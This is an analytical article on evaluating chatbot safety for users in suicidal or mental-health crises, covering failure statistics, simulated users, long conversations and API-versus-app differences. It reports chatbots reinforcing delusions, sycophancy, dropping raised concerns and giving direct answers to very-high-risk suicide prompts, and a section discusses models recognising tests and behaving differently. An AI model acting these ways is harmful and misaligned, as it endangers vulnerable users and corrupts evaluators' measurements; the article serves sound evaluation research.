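If a model fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that makes this chance less than 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n unless the test is very small. So after n trials with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

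If a test of 100 conversations finds no failures, the failure rate could therefore still be up to 3 per cent. With 1,000 conversations, it could be up to 0.3 per cent. The Decoder's figure for suicidal planning or intent is 1.2 million people a week. If each of them had one conversation of the kind tested, a 3 per cent failure rate would affect 36,000 people a week and a 0.3 per cent rate would affect 3,600. To bring the upper limit below 100 people a week, a developer would need to test more than 36,000 conversations and find no failures.

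The actual number could be far below these upper limits, which assume that the test conversations are a random sample of the conversations these people have. A clean result is more reassuring than the rule implies if the test is harder than real use, and less reassuring if the test consists mostly of short, plain statements of intent.

The usual formula for a margin of error, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), is unsuitable when a model passes every conversation, because it gives a margin of zero. A developer who used it could publish "100 per cent ± 0" after only 20 conversations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that such margins are too narrow for small tests in general. In simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should contain the true score 95 per cent of the time did so only 92.5 per cent of the time. The paper recommends other methods, such as the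 Wilson interval, which gives an upper limit of 3.7 per cent for the failure rate after 100 trials without a failure.

The trials should also include only conversations in which the chatbot could have missed a crisis. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) found no missed crises in 600 random conversations with a mental-health chatbot and used the rule of three to set an upper limit of 0.5 per cent of all conversations. But only six of the 600 involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. For a sample that small, the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives an upper limit of 39 per cent of such conversations.

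Tests of ordinary size are too small to detect very rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a model may appear safe in a small trial and still produce dangerous replies when it handles billions of requests. They propose estimating how likely each test query is to cause the unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so researchers can extrapolate to up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. Their examples include help with dangerous chemical synthesis, but nobody appears to have published such a forecast for crisis responses.

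### From messages to conversations

For a person in crisis, one very bad chatbot reply may matter more than many good ones. OpenAI's dynamic tests count messages, so calculating the share of conversations with at least one violation also requires knowing how long the conversations were and how the violations were distributed among them.

OpenAI does not state how long the conversations are. The table compares the self-harm results of GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor on the assumption that each conversation has 20 replies from the model.

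| Model | Messages with a violation | Conversations with a violation, if they all fall in the same conversations | If each message fails independently | If they are spread as widely as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 3.3% | about 3% | 49% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.9% | about 10% | 88% | 100% |

If 9.9 per cent of messages break the policy and violations are independent, the chance that a 20-message conversation contains at least one is 1 − 0.901²⁰, or 88 per cent. This is probably too high for real models, which tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies, so one violation makes another more likely. For example, 10 per cent of conversations might go badly wrong, with 70 per cent of their messages breaking the policy. To give the same overall rate, about 3 per cent of messages in the other conversations would also have to break it, and about 53 per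 cent of all conversations would then contain a violation.

The possible ranges for the two models overlap, so the published scores do not establish that GPT-5.6 Sol had more bad conversations, although it clearly had more bad messages. The scores also don't distinguish a model that makes occasional slips with many users from one that repeatedly fails a few users, and a developer would have to fix those two problems differently.

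For factual accuracy, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 Sol gives both the percentage of claims that contain an error and the percentage of responses with at least one error. OpenAI also uses separate sets of prompts for typical fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had flagged mistakes, and high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. Readers can therefore see whether the model does worse on past failures than on typical questions, but the card has no such comparison for mental health.

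### Reweighting test results to real use

A test with too many hard cases can still yield an estimate for real use if the developer knows how common each kind of case is. The formula is

failure rate in real use = Σ (share of real traffic × failure rate), summed over all types of situation

The table applies it to two imaginary models, using invented numbers. The shares cover only conversations in which a user shows some sign of suicide or self-harm risk.

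| Situation | Share of test | Share of real traffic | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement of suicidal thoughts | 10% | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| Indirect hint | 20% | 55% | 4% | 8% |
| Long conversation with earlier bad replies | 60% | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Dangerous request presented as fiction or research | 10% | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| **Failure rate on the test** | | | **13.7%** | **8.5%** |
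| **Failure rate in real traffic** | | | **4.3%** | **6.0%** |

Model B looks much safer on the test because it does better in long conversations, which make up most of the test. In real traffic it fails more often than Model A, because indirect hints are far more common there and it misses more of them. If every failure were equally serious, a developer who chose by test score would release the wrong model.

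The test in this example overstates both models' failure rates, but a different test could understate them. If a test contained only plain statements of suicidal thoughts, both models would fail 1 per cent of the time.

The result also depends heavily on the traffic shares. If long conversations with earlier bad replies made up 25 per cent of real traffic instead of 5, and the share of plain statements fell by the same amount, Model A's real failure rate would nearly double to 8.1 per cent.

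OpenAI has published an estimate of how many messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, but not how those messages divide into situations like these. It also has not published the make-up of its test sets or the failure rate for each type of case, so outsiders can't do this calculation for ChatGPT.

Overall traffic figures don't help much in estimating how often a chatbot fails when messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In GPT-5.4's traffic, 3.7 replies per 100,000 broke the self-harm policy, and OpenAI had estimated that 50 in every 100,000 messages showed such signs. If all the violations were replies to these messages, the model failed on about 7 per cent of them, or about 4 per cent if half of the messages OpenAI counted were the chatbot's own. Both rates are well above GPT-5.4's failure rate of 1.3 per cent on hard cases, which makes little sense if ordinary cases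 are easier. The figures are probably not comparable, because they come from different models and dates. Even a tiny rate of false alarms by the automated judge across all the unrelated messages would also inflate the number of violations.

A developer with access to the traffic could do much better, but the formula also requires the test cases within each type of situation to be typical of real ones. If the developer picks the most difficult hints and the worst of the long conversations, the failure rates in the table will be too high, even if the traffic shares are correct. Williams and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tried, a version of this approach for rare dangers, in which researchers would deliberately sample more of the risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling.

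### Crisis cases in public health benchmarks

Public benchmarks, which are test sets that anyone can run, are easier to examine because their questions are available. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) classified 18,707 consumer health queries from six public benchmarks. Suicidal thoughts appeared in 73 queries (0.39 per cent) and self-harm in 36 (0.19 per cent). The researchers, who all work for Apple, used GPT-5.2 to label most of the queries and counted only explicit mentions, so they may have missed some indirect ones.

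A share of 0.39 per cent isn't necessarily too low. It is several times the share of ChatGPT messages that show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, although the ChatGPT figure covers messages on every subject, not only health. But the number of cases is small, especially for conversations, the format that matters most for chatbots. Of the 73 queries about suicidal thoughts, 62 came from a set of posts to online medical forums. Only nine came from the group of benchmarks that includes simulated conversations and data from wearable devices.

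That group includes HealthBench, a set of 5,000 simulated health conversations whose results OpenAI publishes in its system cards. Nine conversations could shift the average score by only about 0.2 percentage points, even if a model went from full marks to zero on all nine. A high HealthBench score is therefore almost no evidence about how a model responds to suicidal users.

Rajkomar and colleagues propose that every health benchmark should include a profile of its queries, much as medical trials report who took part. A profile would show readers when a high average rests on very few crisis cases, but it would not add more crisis cases. A model that handled all nine crisis conversations well could still fail on up to 28 per cent of similar ones.

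## Long conversations, simulated users and models that notice a test

Even a test with thousands of crisis cases can miss failures if every case is a single message. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who enthusiastically tells ChatGPT they can drive around the clock because two nights without sleep showed them they are invincible. The user doesn't mention feeling ill, and OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might take the message as play, ask curious questions and subtly reinforce the belief. A test made up of plain statements such as "I want to die" would not reveal that problem.

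Earlier messages can also change what a later one means. A request for help with a letter to a sister is ordinary, unless the user wrote an hour earlier, "I won't be here next week." Users also turn down the helpline, insist that they were joking, or ask again in different words. Single-message tests can't show how a chatbot handles any of this.

### Safeguards in long exchanges

In the same post, dated 26 August 2025, OpenAI said that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a helpline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI did not say how often this happened or how many messages it took. Models' tendency to stay consistent with their earlier replies may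 be part of the cause.

Nine months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that an update had improved safe responses by 50 per cent in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI gave no starting rate, but it cannot have been above 67 per cent if the rate rose by half, or above 50 per cent if it rose by 50 percentage points. On either reading, the model failed to give the intended response at least a third of the time before the update. If OpenAI instead meant that failures had halved, the figure sets no limit on the starting rate.

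OpenAI also tested cases in which the warning signs were spread over separate conversations. Performance on suicide and self-harm in these cases improved by 39 per cent with GPT-5.5 Instant, so by the same reasoning the starting rate was at most 72 per cent. Both limits apply only to OpenAI's deliberately challenging cases.

### The GPT-4o figures in the Raine lawsuit

OpenAI published its August 2025 post on the day the family of Adam Raine sued the company. Raine, a 16-year-old from California, had died by suicide that April after long use of ChatGPT. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, the GPT-5 system card gives GPT-4o, the model Raine used, scores on self-harm instructions of 100 per cent in tests with single prompts and 73.5 per cent in tests with conversations of several turns. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI created an illusion of safety by using isolated questions to test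 a product built for long conversations.

The same scores appear in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which compares two publicly downloadable models with older ones.

| Model | Older test, self-harm | Newer test, self-harm intent | Newer test, self-harm instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.849 | 0.735 |
| o4-mini | 1.000 | 0.862 | 0.901 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.995 | 0.950 | 0.910 |
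| gpt-oss-20b | 0.984 | 0.893 | 0.899 |

The plaintiffs therefore quote the numbers correctly but describe them as success rates for "identifying" self-harm. The metric is not_unsafe, so a model could pass without recognising that the user was at risk.

Conversations in the newer test, Production Benchmarks, are less straightforward as well as longer. GPT-4o's score for requests involving violent crime fell from 1.000 on the older test to 0.633 on the newer one, a larger drop than for self-harm. Some of the drop in the self-harm score probably comes from harder requests. Neither test isolates the effect of length, which would require giving a model the same request at the start of a conversation and again after many messages.

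The plaintiffs are right to make the more modest claim that a perfect score on the older test was poor evidence of how GPT-4o would behave in a long, difficult conversation.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. The company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). But a model can recommend help many times and still give a dangerous answer later, which is the kind of failure OpenAI had described in August.

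### Teenagers who hint and push back

Testers who write as troubled users can see how a chatbot responds when signs of a problem appear slowly. For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), the US nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists from Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm lab wrote to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as teenagers, using teen accounts where the company offered them. The test covered 13 mental-health conditions. Some prompts were isolated and explicit, while others were part of extended conversations in which symptoms emerged gradually.

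All four chatbots generally handled direct statements about suicide and self-harm well, but Common Sense Media found that their performance "degraded dramatically" in the longer conversations. When one tester, who had already described symptoms of psychosis, claimed to have made a tool that predicted the future, Gemini responded enthusiastically and asked how it worked. Meta AI recognised a possible eating disorder, then dropped the concern when the tester blamed an upset stomach. Claude did better in one conversation, connecting several impulsive decisions and becoming more insistent as the tester played them down.

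These transcripts can't establish a failure rate. Comparing the short and long tests also doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the short prompts were explicit while the long conversations relied on hints. A chatbot might miss the same hint in a first message.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of a simulated teenager's behaviour on a conversation with a chatbot. The researchers, from Stanford and the testing company Vals AI, expanded 106 scenarios written by clinicians into 983 variants and had a language model play the teenager. When the conversation reached a chosen point, such as the chatbot refusing a request, they copied it and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. Everything before that reply was identical, so a consistent difference in what followed must come from the teenager's behaviour.

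They ran 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges with 18 chatbots through the API. In about half, they used a system prompt to tell the chatbot that the user was 13 to 17 years old and that it should put the teenager's safety first. The table shows how many percentage points the failure rate rose when the teenager pushed back on a limit instead of accepting it.

| What the chatbot should avoid | Rise without the added prompt | Rise with the added prompt |
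|---|---|---|
| Helping with substance misuse | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| Giving a mental-health diagnosis | 11.8 | 9.9 |
| Giving inappropriate medication advice | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| Giving a medical diagnosis | 7.3 | 4.5 |

These increases cover only chatbots that set a limit at first. The comparison excluded a chatbot that offered a diagnosis straight away, because the teenager had no limit to push against.

Turning down outside help had a larger effect on one measure, emotional dependence, where it raised failures by 17.6 points without the added prompt and by 1.6 points with it. But averaged over all the safety criteria, it raised the failure rate only from 19.9 to 23.7 per cent without the prompt, and hardly at all with it.

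The study's headline failure rates are much higher, at 43.3 per cent without the prompt and 24.9 per cent with it. This is partly because Mock and colleagues count a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any of the scenario's roughly nine variants. A teenager who has one conversation gives the chatbot fewer chances to fail, so the headline rates do not measure the risk in a single chat.

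Chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52 per cent of the cases where the criterion applied, and the prompt did not change that.

Common Sense Media suggests that chatbots miss such signs because they process messages somewhat independently of one another. The SAFE-Teen results suggest that chatbots may also sometimes notice a sign without treating it as a safety concern. Nine of the chatbots save the reasoning they write before replying, and Mock and colleagues had a language model check whether it mentioned details that clinicians had marked as important. At the opening message, the chatbots left a marked detail out of their reasoning 1 per cent of the time and mentioned it without treating it as a safety concern another 30 per cent of the time. When the teenager later disclosed something, they treated it as a concern in their reasoning 89 per cent of the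 time if the disclosure was full and 79 per cent if it was partial.

Replies often failed even when the chatbot had noticed the risk. When its reasoning mentioned a risk but did not include a plan for every step the rubric required, 58 per cent of replies failed, compared with 66 per cent when it mentioned no risk and 14 per cent when it mentioned the risk and included a plan for every step. In some cases a chatbot deliberately skipped a step, nearly always because the teenager had already refused help. A counsellor might also briefly drop the subject to keep a teenager talking, so a few of these failures may be debatable. Saved reasoning can also omit some of what shaped a reply, and a model may be more likely both to notice the risk and to respond well in easier cases.

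### A simulation built from documented cases

The scenarios in SAFE-Teen came from clinicians. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) instead began with 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had apparently contributed to serious harm, three each of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide.

The researchers used GPT-5 to summarise what the chatbot had done in each case and what followed. They then varied the person's age group, gender and income, which gave 24 combinations, and had GPT-5 write five scenarios for each, for a total of 18 × 24 × 5 = 2,160 scenarios. In each, the user's messages moved through the stages of a clinical model, from early warning signs to a crisis.

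Four models responded: GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 and Sao10K Euryale. This produced 157,054 turns, about 18 per conversation. The researchers did not grade the 17,246 opening turns, which only set up the scenario. An automated judge rated 36.97 per cent of the remaining replies as making further harm more likely, 52.95 per cent as making it less likely and 10.08 per cent as making no difference.

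The 37 per cent figure is an average over four very different models, so it is not an estimate for ChatGPT or any other product. It also depends on simulated users whose condition follows the clinical model's set sequence of stages. A real person might calm down after a good reply, and the conversation would never reach the later stages.

The grading is a more serious limitation. The chatbots saw the whole conversation, but the judge saw only the scenario and one turn at a time. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues chose this to keep the judgements independent, but it meant the judge could not tell whether a reply contradicted an earlier warning or agreed with a delusion for the tenth time. The study can therefore miss harm that builds up over several turns, even though it includes 157,054 of them.

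### How a simulated user is built

Most large multi-turn tests now use a language model to play the user. OpenAI introduced its version, the dynamic tests, shortly before it released GPT-5.3 Instant. The test designer has to write the character and decide what it reveals and when the conversation ends.

A simulated user might be Daniel, a 34-year-old who has lost his job and separated from his wife. He writes short messages without capital letters and wants help with his CV. The designer also gives him a risk level that the chatbot can't see: he thinks about suicide every day but has no plan. The grader can check the conversation against this fact. If the chatbot improves the CV and wishes Daniel luck, the transcript looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know about his suicidal thoughts.

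Daniel's disclosure style determines how hard the test is, even when his persona and risk level stay the same. He might state his suicidal thoughts in the second message or mention only that he isn't sleeping. If the chatbot asks directly about suicidal thoughts, he might admit them or deny them. The test measures how well the chatbot responds to a disclosure when he is open, and whether it ever asks when he is guarded.

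In SAFE-Teen, clinicians wrote each simulated teenager's opening message and a series of checkpoints with facts to reveal or aims to pursue. The simulator wrote each later message based on the current checkpoint and the chatbot's last reply. This keeps conversations with different chatbots comparable while still letting the teenager respond to the chatbot.

The rule for ending a test conversation can change a model's score even if its behaviour stays the same. Suppose a model gives a bad reply 2 per cent of the time, however long the conversation has lasted. The chance of at least one bad reply is 18 per cent after ten exchanges and 64 per cent after fifty. To show that safeguards weaken, a researcher needs the failure rate at each point in the conversation, preferably for the same conversations throughout. If satisfied users leave early, the later turns will come mostly from difficult conversations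 and the model will appear to get worse.

Some tests keep searching until a model fails. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), which automates this search, found significant failures in 91 to 99.7 per cent of cases, depending on the model. As with other deliberately hard cases, these are not failure rates for ordinary use.

The length of real use is also hard to reproduce. Sophie Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT filled nearly 1,800 pages, while 20 exchanges might fill a few dozen. Mock and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not capture long-term use.

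### Checking whether simulated users are realistic

Language models are trained to be helpful and clear, which makes them less realistic when they play someone in distress. They tend to write too much, and may describe a feeling precisely where a real user would write "idk", disclose suicidal thoughts at the first kind question, or agree to call a friend and feel better by the next message. These faults make a test easier and probably raise the score. A simulator told to pursue a harmful request no matter how the chatbot responds will have the opposite effect if few real users are that persistent.

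Researchers often ask clinicians whether simulated conversations are believable. For SAFE-Teen, four clinicians compared two candidate simulators without knowing which was which. They rated GPT-5.6 Terra "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5. They rated GPT-5.4 Mini "very realistic" in 4, "mostly realistic" in 7 and "mixed" in 1. The researchers chose Terra, although chance could easily produce a difference that small.

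The clinicians also knew that every conversation was simulated, so they were judging whether a teenager might plausibly write this way. Mixing in real conversations and asking the clinicians to pick out the simulated ones would be a stricter check. No teenagers checked the messages. In other tests of this kind, clinicians have given mixed ratings for realism and for how well a character conveyed its intended level of risk.

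Checking conversations one at a time also can't show whether the whole set is realistic. If a hundred simulated users all accept help after two suggestions, each conversation is plausible on its own but the set is not, and a chatbot that gives up after the second refusal would pass every test. Stamatis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how closely the language in the usual simulated test sets matches that of real users.

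One remedy is to train the simulator on real conversations. *Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization* (2025) describes a method in which one model writes the user's messages and another tries to distinguish them from genuine ones. The first improves by learning to fool the second. Simulators trained on real conversations exposed far more problems in mental-health support chatbots than a model without this training did. The failure rates they produced also correlated strongly with real ones across versions of the chatbot.

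That correlation is better evidence than a clinician's impression because it tests whether the simulation predicts anything, but it doesn't guarantee that the simulated rates are right. If simulated users produced exactly three times as many failures as real users with every chatbot, the correlation would be perfect even though every simulated rate would be too high.

Most outside researchers have no real conversations from ChatGPT or Claude to train on. For an evaluation published on 31 August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, anonymised information about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. Transluce used this partial substitute to make its 157 simulated users more realistic, and released it as a dataset called MHUsage. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that the companies scanned a week of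 chats and sent Transluce patterns, not the conversations themselves.

Summary data about real conversations can correct some faults in simulated users without exposing anyone's messages. If real users usually write two short sentences and simulated ones write two paragraphs, the designer can shorten the simulated messages. Summary data is harder to use for learning how a particular person reacts to being asked about suicide, because the reaction may depend on everything that came before. A week of data may also miss people whose crises develop over months, and people may use other chatbots differently from ChatGPT and Claude.

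Transluce designed many of its simulated users as difficult edge cases, so they are not a representative mix. Even if their messages were more realistic, the average scores would still need reweighting to reflect ordinary traffic.

### Models that recognise a test

A simulated user who seems artificial to a clinician may seem artificial to the chatbot too. Language models learn from text that includes descriptions of AI tests, and they can detect signs of a test, such as a neatly written persona or a conversation in which every message raises the stakes. A model that detects a test may behave differently than it would with a real user.

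In most safety tests, the worry is that a model that notices the test will behave better than usual and score too high. In mental-health tests, the score could also be too low, because a model that concludes that Daniel is fictional might continue the scene as role-play and take less care over his safety.

A simple calculation shows how much recognition could matter. If a model recognises a share q of the test conversations, then

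measured failure rate = q × failure rate when it recognises the test + (1 − q) × failure rate when it does not

Suppose a model's published failure rate is 5 per cent. If it recognises half the conversations as tests and fails on 1 per cent of those, it must fail on 9 per cent of the rest, nearly twice the published rate. If it instead fails on 9 per cent of the conversations it recognises, its failure rate on the others must be 1 per cent.

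Developers can search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this misses cases in which the model recognises a test without mentioning it. Comparing failure rates between conversations with and without such remarks can also mislead, because the most extreme scenarios may be both the easiest to recognise as tests and the hardest to handle. A better experiment would present the same crisis with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the replies.

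Mock and colleagues searched the saved reasoning for signs that a chatbot had noticed a risk or the user's age. Someone could search the same text for suspicions that the teenager was not real. Until researchers do this for crisis conversations, evidence of test recognition in coding or cybersecurity tasks is a weak basis for estimating how much it changes mental-health scores, or even whether it raises or lowers them.

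OpenAI's Production Benchmarks and Anthropic's stress test both start from real conversations, which should give models fewer signs that they are being tested. Publishing a test may make models more likely to recognise it. Transluce released its personas and more than 50,000 transcripts so that others could check its work, and future models may be trained on them. Mock and colleagues withheld their full scenarios because some involve abuse or requests for suicide methods. This also keeps the scenarios out of training data, but it makes the study harder to check.

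More realistic simulations would reduce the problem but not remove it. OpenAI accepts that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use, so it argues that developers should combine testing before release with limited, monitored deployment.

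## Testing through the API and testing the consumer app

Even a test with a realistic simulated user can mislead if it doesn't use the same product people use. Most researchers test through the API, while most people in distress use an app. Three independent groups have compared the two, and Anthropic publishes its own comparison in its system cards. Across these comparisons, the app's advantage ranges from almost none to very large.

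### One message by two routes

Suppose a woman opens Claude and writes, "I've sorted out all my things and I finally feel calm." She may mean that she has tidied her flat, but sudden calm after putting one's affairs in order can also be a warning sign of suicide.

Anthropic requires users of its app to be 18 or over, and she had to confirm her age when she opened her account. If she had said in a conversation that she was 16, a classifier would have flagged it for review, and Anthropic would have disabled the account once it confirmed she was a minor.

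The app assembles the text the model reads, starting with Anthropic's system prompt, which the company publishes and which includes guidance on sensitive conversations. An app with a memory feature may add details from earlier chats, such as a recent bereavement. The conversation so far follows, ending with the user's new message.

The reply also depends on the model and its reasoning setting. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says the app offers that model only with extended reasoning on. Developers using the API can turn it off.

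A separate classifier also scans the conversation for signs of suicidal thoughts, including fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm. If it detects any, the app shows a banner that lets her chat with a trained professional, call a helpline or find services in her country. The contacts come from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries. The banner doesn't depend on the model's reply, so she might see a helpline number even if the model misses the hint and congratulates her on her tidy flat. The classifier could also miss a hint that the model detects.

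An API call with nothing added would leave out all of these layers, so the model would have only her sentence to go on.

OpenAI has confirmed a different set of layers for ChatGPT, including the router, safety summaries, alerts to parents and extra protections for teenagers. It also offers API endpoints (addresses to which software sends requests) that are meant to match the models in ChatGPT. But *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found no indication that the router operates when software requests GPT-4o through these endpoints. The paper lists other possible differences between the API and ChatGPT that outsiders can't easily check, such as further training, access to tools, safety filters, and quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save computing power.

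### Twenty exchanges with GPT-4o and GPT-5

Kirgis and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, ran the same 14 opening messages with GPT-4o and GPT-5, each through the API and in the ChatGPT app, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 exchanges each. Five of the openings suggested mania or psychosis, five involved conspiracy theories, and four covered other subjects, such as AI consciousness and half-formed scientific theories. In one of the 14, a user who had slept for two hours believed that lifts were stopping at the floors he thought of, and wanted a plan to make the most of this state.

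Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user as a trusting "seeker" who would follow the chatbot into delusional thinking but would not initiate it. For the app tests, research assistants copied every message between Kimi K2 and ChatGPT by hand, which helps explain why such tests are rare.

Two assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviours and four helpful ones. They scored the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and a reply could contain several instances. The researchers added up these scores and divided by the number of replies. The table gives the main averages.

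| Points per reply | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Emotional or narrative escalation | 3.01 | 1.73 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Harmful advice | 1.12 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| All helpful behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
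| Referral to outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o scored about 1.7 times as high for harmful behaviour through the API as in the app. GPT-5 scored 0.31 points worse in the app, but chance could easily produce that difference, since its standard error is about 0.77. GPT-5 also scored better for helpful behaviour through the API than in the app. That difference is larger, but chance could plausibly explain it too.

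These differences affect how much safer GPT-5 appears to be than GPT-4o. Harmful behaviour fell by 85 per cent from GPT-4o to GPT-5 through the API, but by 69 per cent in the app. Testing only the API would have correctly shown that GPT-5 was much better, but would have overstated the improvement for ChatGPT users.

GPT-4o scored 40 times as high in the app as through the API for referring users to outside help, but this ratio rests on little data. The API score was only about six points over 280 replies, so a few more referrals through the API would have greatly lowered the ratio. Kirgis and colleagues also describe GPT-5 in the app as averaging nearly one sycophantic behaviour per reply, but their figure of 0.78 is an average of points. Each instance earns at least one point, so GPT-5 averaged at most 0.78 instances per reply, and probably fewer.

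The assistants often disagreed about individual replies, and their scores correlated at 0.41 across all eight behaviours. The main results still held whichever assistant's grades the researchers used, and when GPT-5 did the grading.

GPT-4o produced less harmful behaviour in the app than through the API, but the gap was largest at the start of a conversation and had nearly closed after about 15 exchanges. In the app, GPT-4o referred users to help most often around the fourth exchange and then less and less, while GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on. If the app's system prompt caused GPT-4o's better start, its influence may have weakened as the conversation grew longer. That would fit OpenAI's admission that safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, although the study doesn't show which layer was responsible.

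The subject of the conversation also mattered. In the app, GPT-4o showed more helpful than harmful behaviour in three of the five conversations about mania or psychosis, but more harmful than helpful behaviour in all five about conspiracies. The averages therefore depend on the mix of conversation openings.

The app tests also left out memory and longer conversations, both of which many users have. The assistants used temporary chats, without memory, so that one conversation could not influence the next. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that memory makes delusion reinforcement worse. The assistants also ran only 20 exchanges, in a single sitting.

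### An endpoint that changed within two months

Sam Paech, one of the study's co-authors, had already run the same 14 openings through the API in mid-August 2025, shortly after GPT-5's release. GPT-5 scored roughly ten times as high for harmful behaviour as for helpful behaviour. In early October, at the same endpoint, it scored higher for helpful behaviour by a similar margin. GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations. GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two dates, so a change in the test probably doesn't explain the difference.

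According to OpenAI's documentation, the GPT-5 endpoint "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT", so it should change when ChatGPT does. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default version of GPT-5 on 3 October. If the October tests took place after that date, their results probably reflect the same update that raised OpenAI's own mental-health score from 0.273 to 0.926. The update could also have affected the comparison between the app and the API. If the assistants held some of the app conversations before 3 October, the two GPT-5 columns in the table are for different models.

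Kirgis and colleagues go too far in concluding that testing models for safety is "practically for naught" when a model can change so much under the same name, because a dated result still describes the model people were using on that date. But researchers do have to choose between an endpoint that follows the app and can change without notice, and a fixed version, such as the August GPT-5 that served as the study's automated judge, which may soon stop matching what the public uses.

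### Thirty prompts, a hundred times each

Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses from AI Chatbots through Consumer-Facing Interfaces and APIs*, compared the two routes on a much larger scale, but with single messages. In February and March 2026, they sent ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama 30 prompts about suicide, which clinicians had sorted into five levels of risk. They sent each prompt 100 times to each chatbot by each route, which gave 30,000 responses.

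An automated classifier labelled each response as direct or not direct, without being given its source. A response counted as direct if it gave specific information or guidance. Refusals, general safety language and replies that only redirected the user to a crisis service did not count.

| Prompts | Direct responses, API | Direct responses, app | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.4% | 62.2% | 15.2 points |
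| High risk | 80.1% | 48.4% | 31.7 points |
| Very high risk | 24.8% | 4.6% | 20.2 points |

Direct answers to the most dangerous prompts were more than five times as common through the API than through the apps. This is the clearest evidence so far that the apps add some kind of protection, but it doesn't show whether that protection comes from a system prompt, a filter or a different version of the model.

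The overall figures are harder to interpret, because a direct answer is sometimes the right one. Someone who asks how common suicide is in their country should get a number. If the 30 prompts were evenly divided among the five risk levels, the top two levels would account for about 10 points of the overall 15-point gap. The other 5 would come from less risky prompts, where giving fewer direct answers may only make a chatbot less useful. For the same reason, the rates over both routes don't rank the five chatbots by safety, even though Claude's was the highest at 78.1 per cent and ChatGPT's was among the lowest at 64.6 per cent.

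Cantor and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 0.09 for the app compared with the API. That sounds far more dramatic than a fall from 77.4 to 62.2 per cent. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the simple calculation is:

- API: 0.774 ÷ 0.226 = 3.42
- App: 0.622 ÷ 0.378 = 1.65
- Odds ratio: 1.65 ÷ 3.42 = 0.48

The 0.09 comes from a mixed-effects model, a regression that accounts for differences between groups of responses. It estimates how the odds change between routes when other factors, such as the prompt's risk level, stay the same. The table partly accounts for risk level by separating the prompts, and its percentages give odds ratios of 0.23 for high-risk prompts and 0.15 for very-high-risk ones, but prompts within a level can also differ widely.

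An invented example shows why averaging over different prompts makes the odds ratio look weaker. In the example, moving from the API to the app multiplies the odds of a direct answer by 0.09 for every prompt.

| Prompt | Direct answers, API | Direct answers, app | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always answered | 99.9% | 98.9% | 0.09 |
| Answered half the time | 50.0% | 8.3% | 0.09 |
| Rarely answered | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.09 |
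| **Average** | **50.3%** | **35.8%** | **0.55** |

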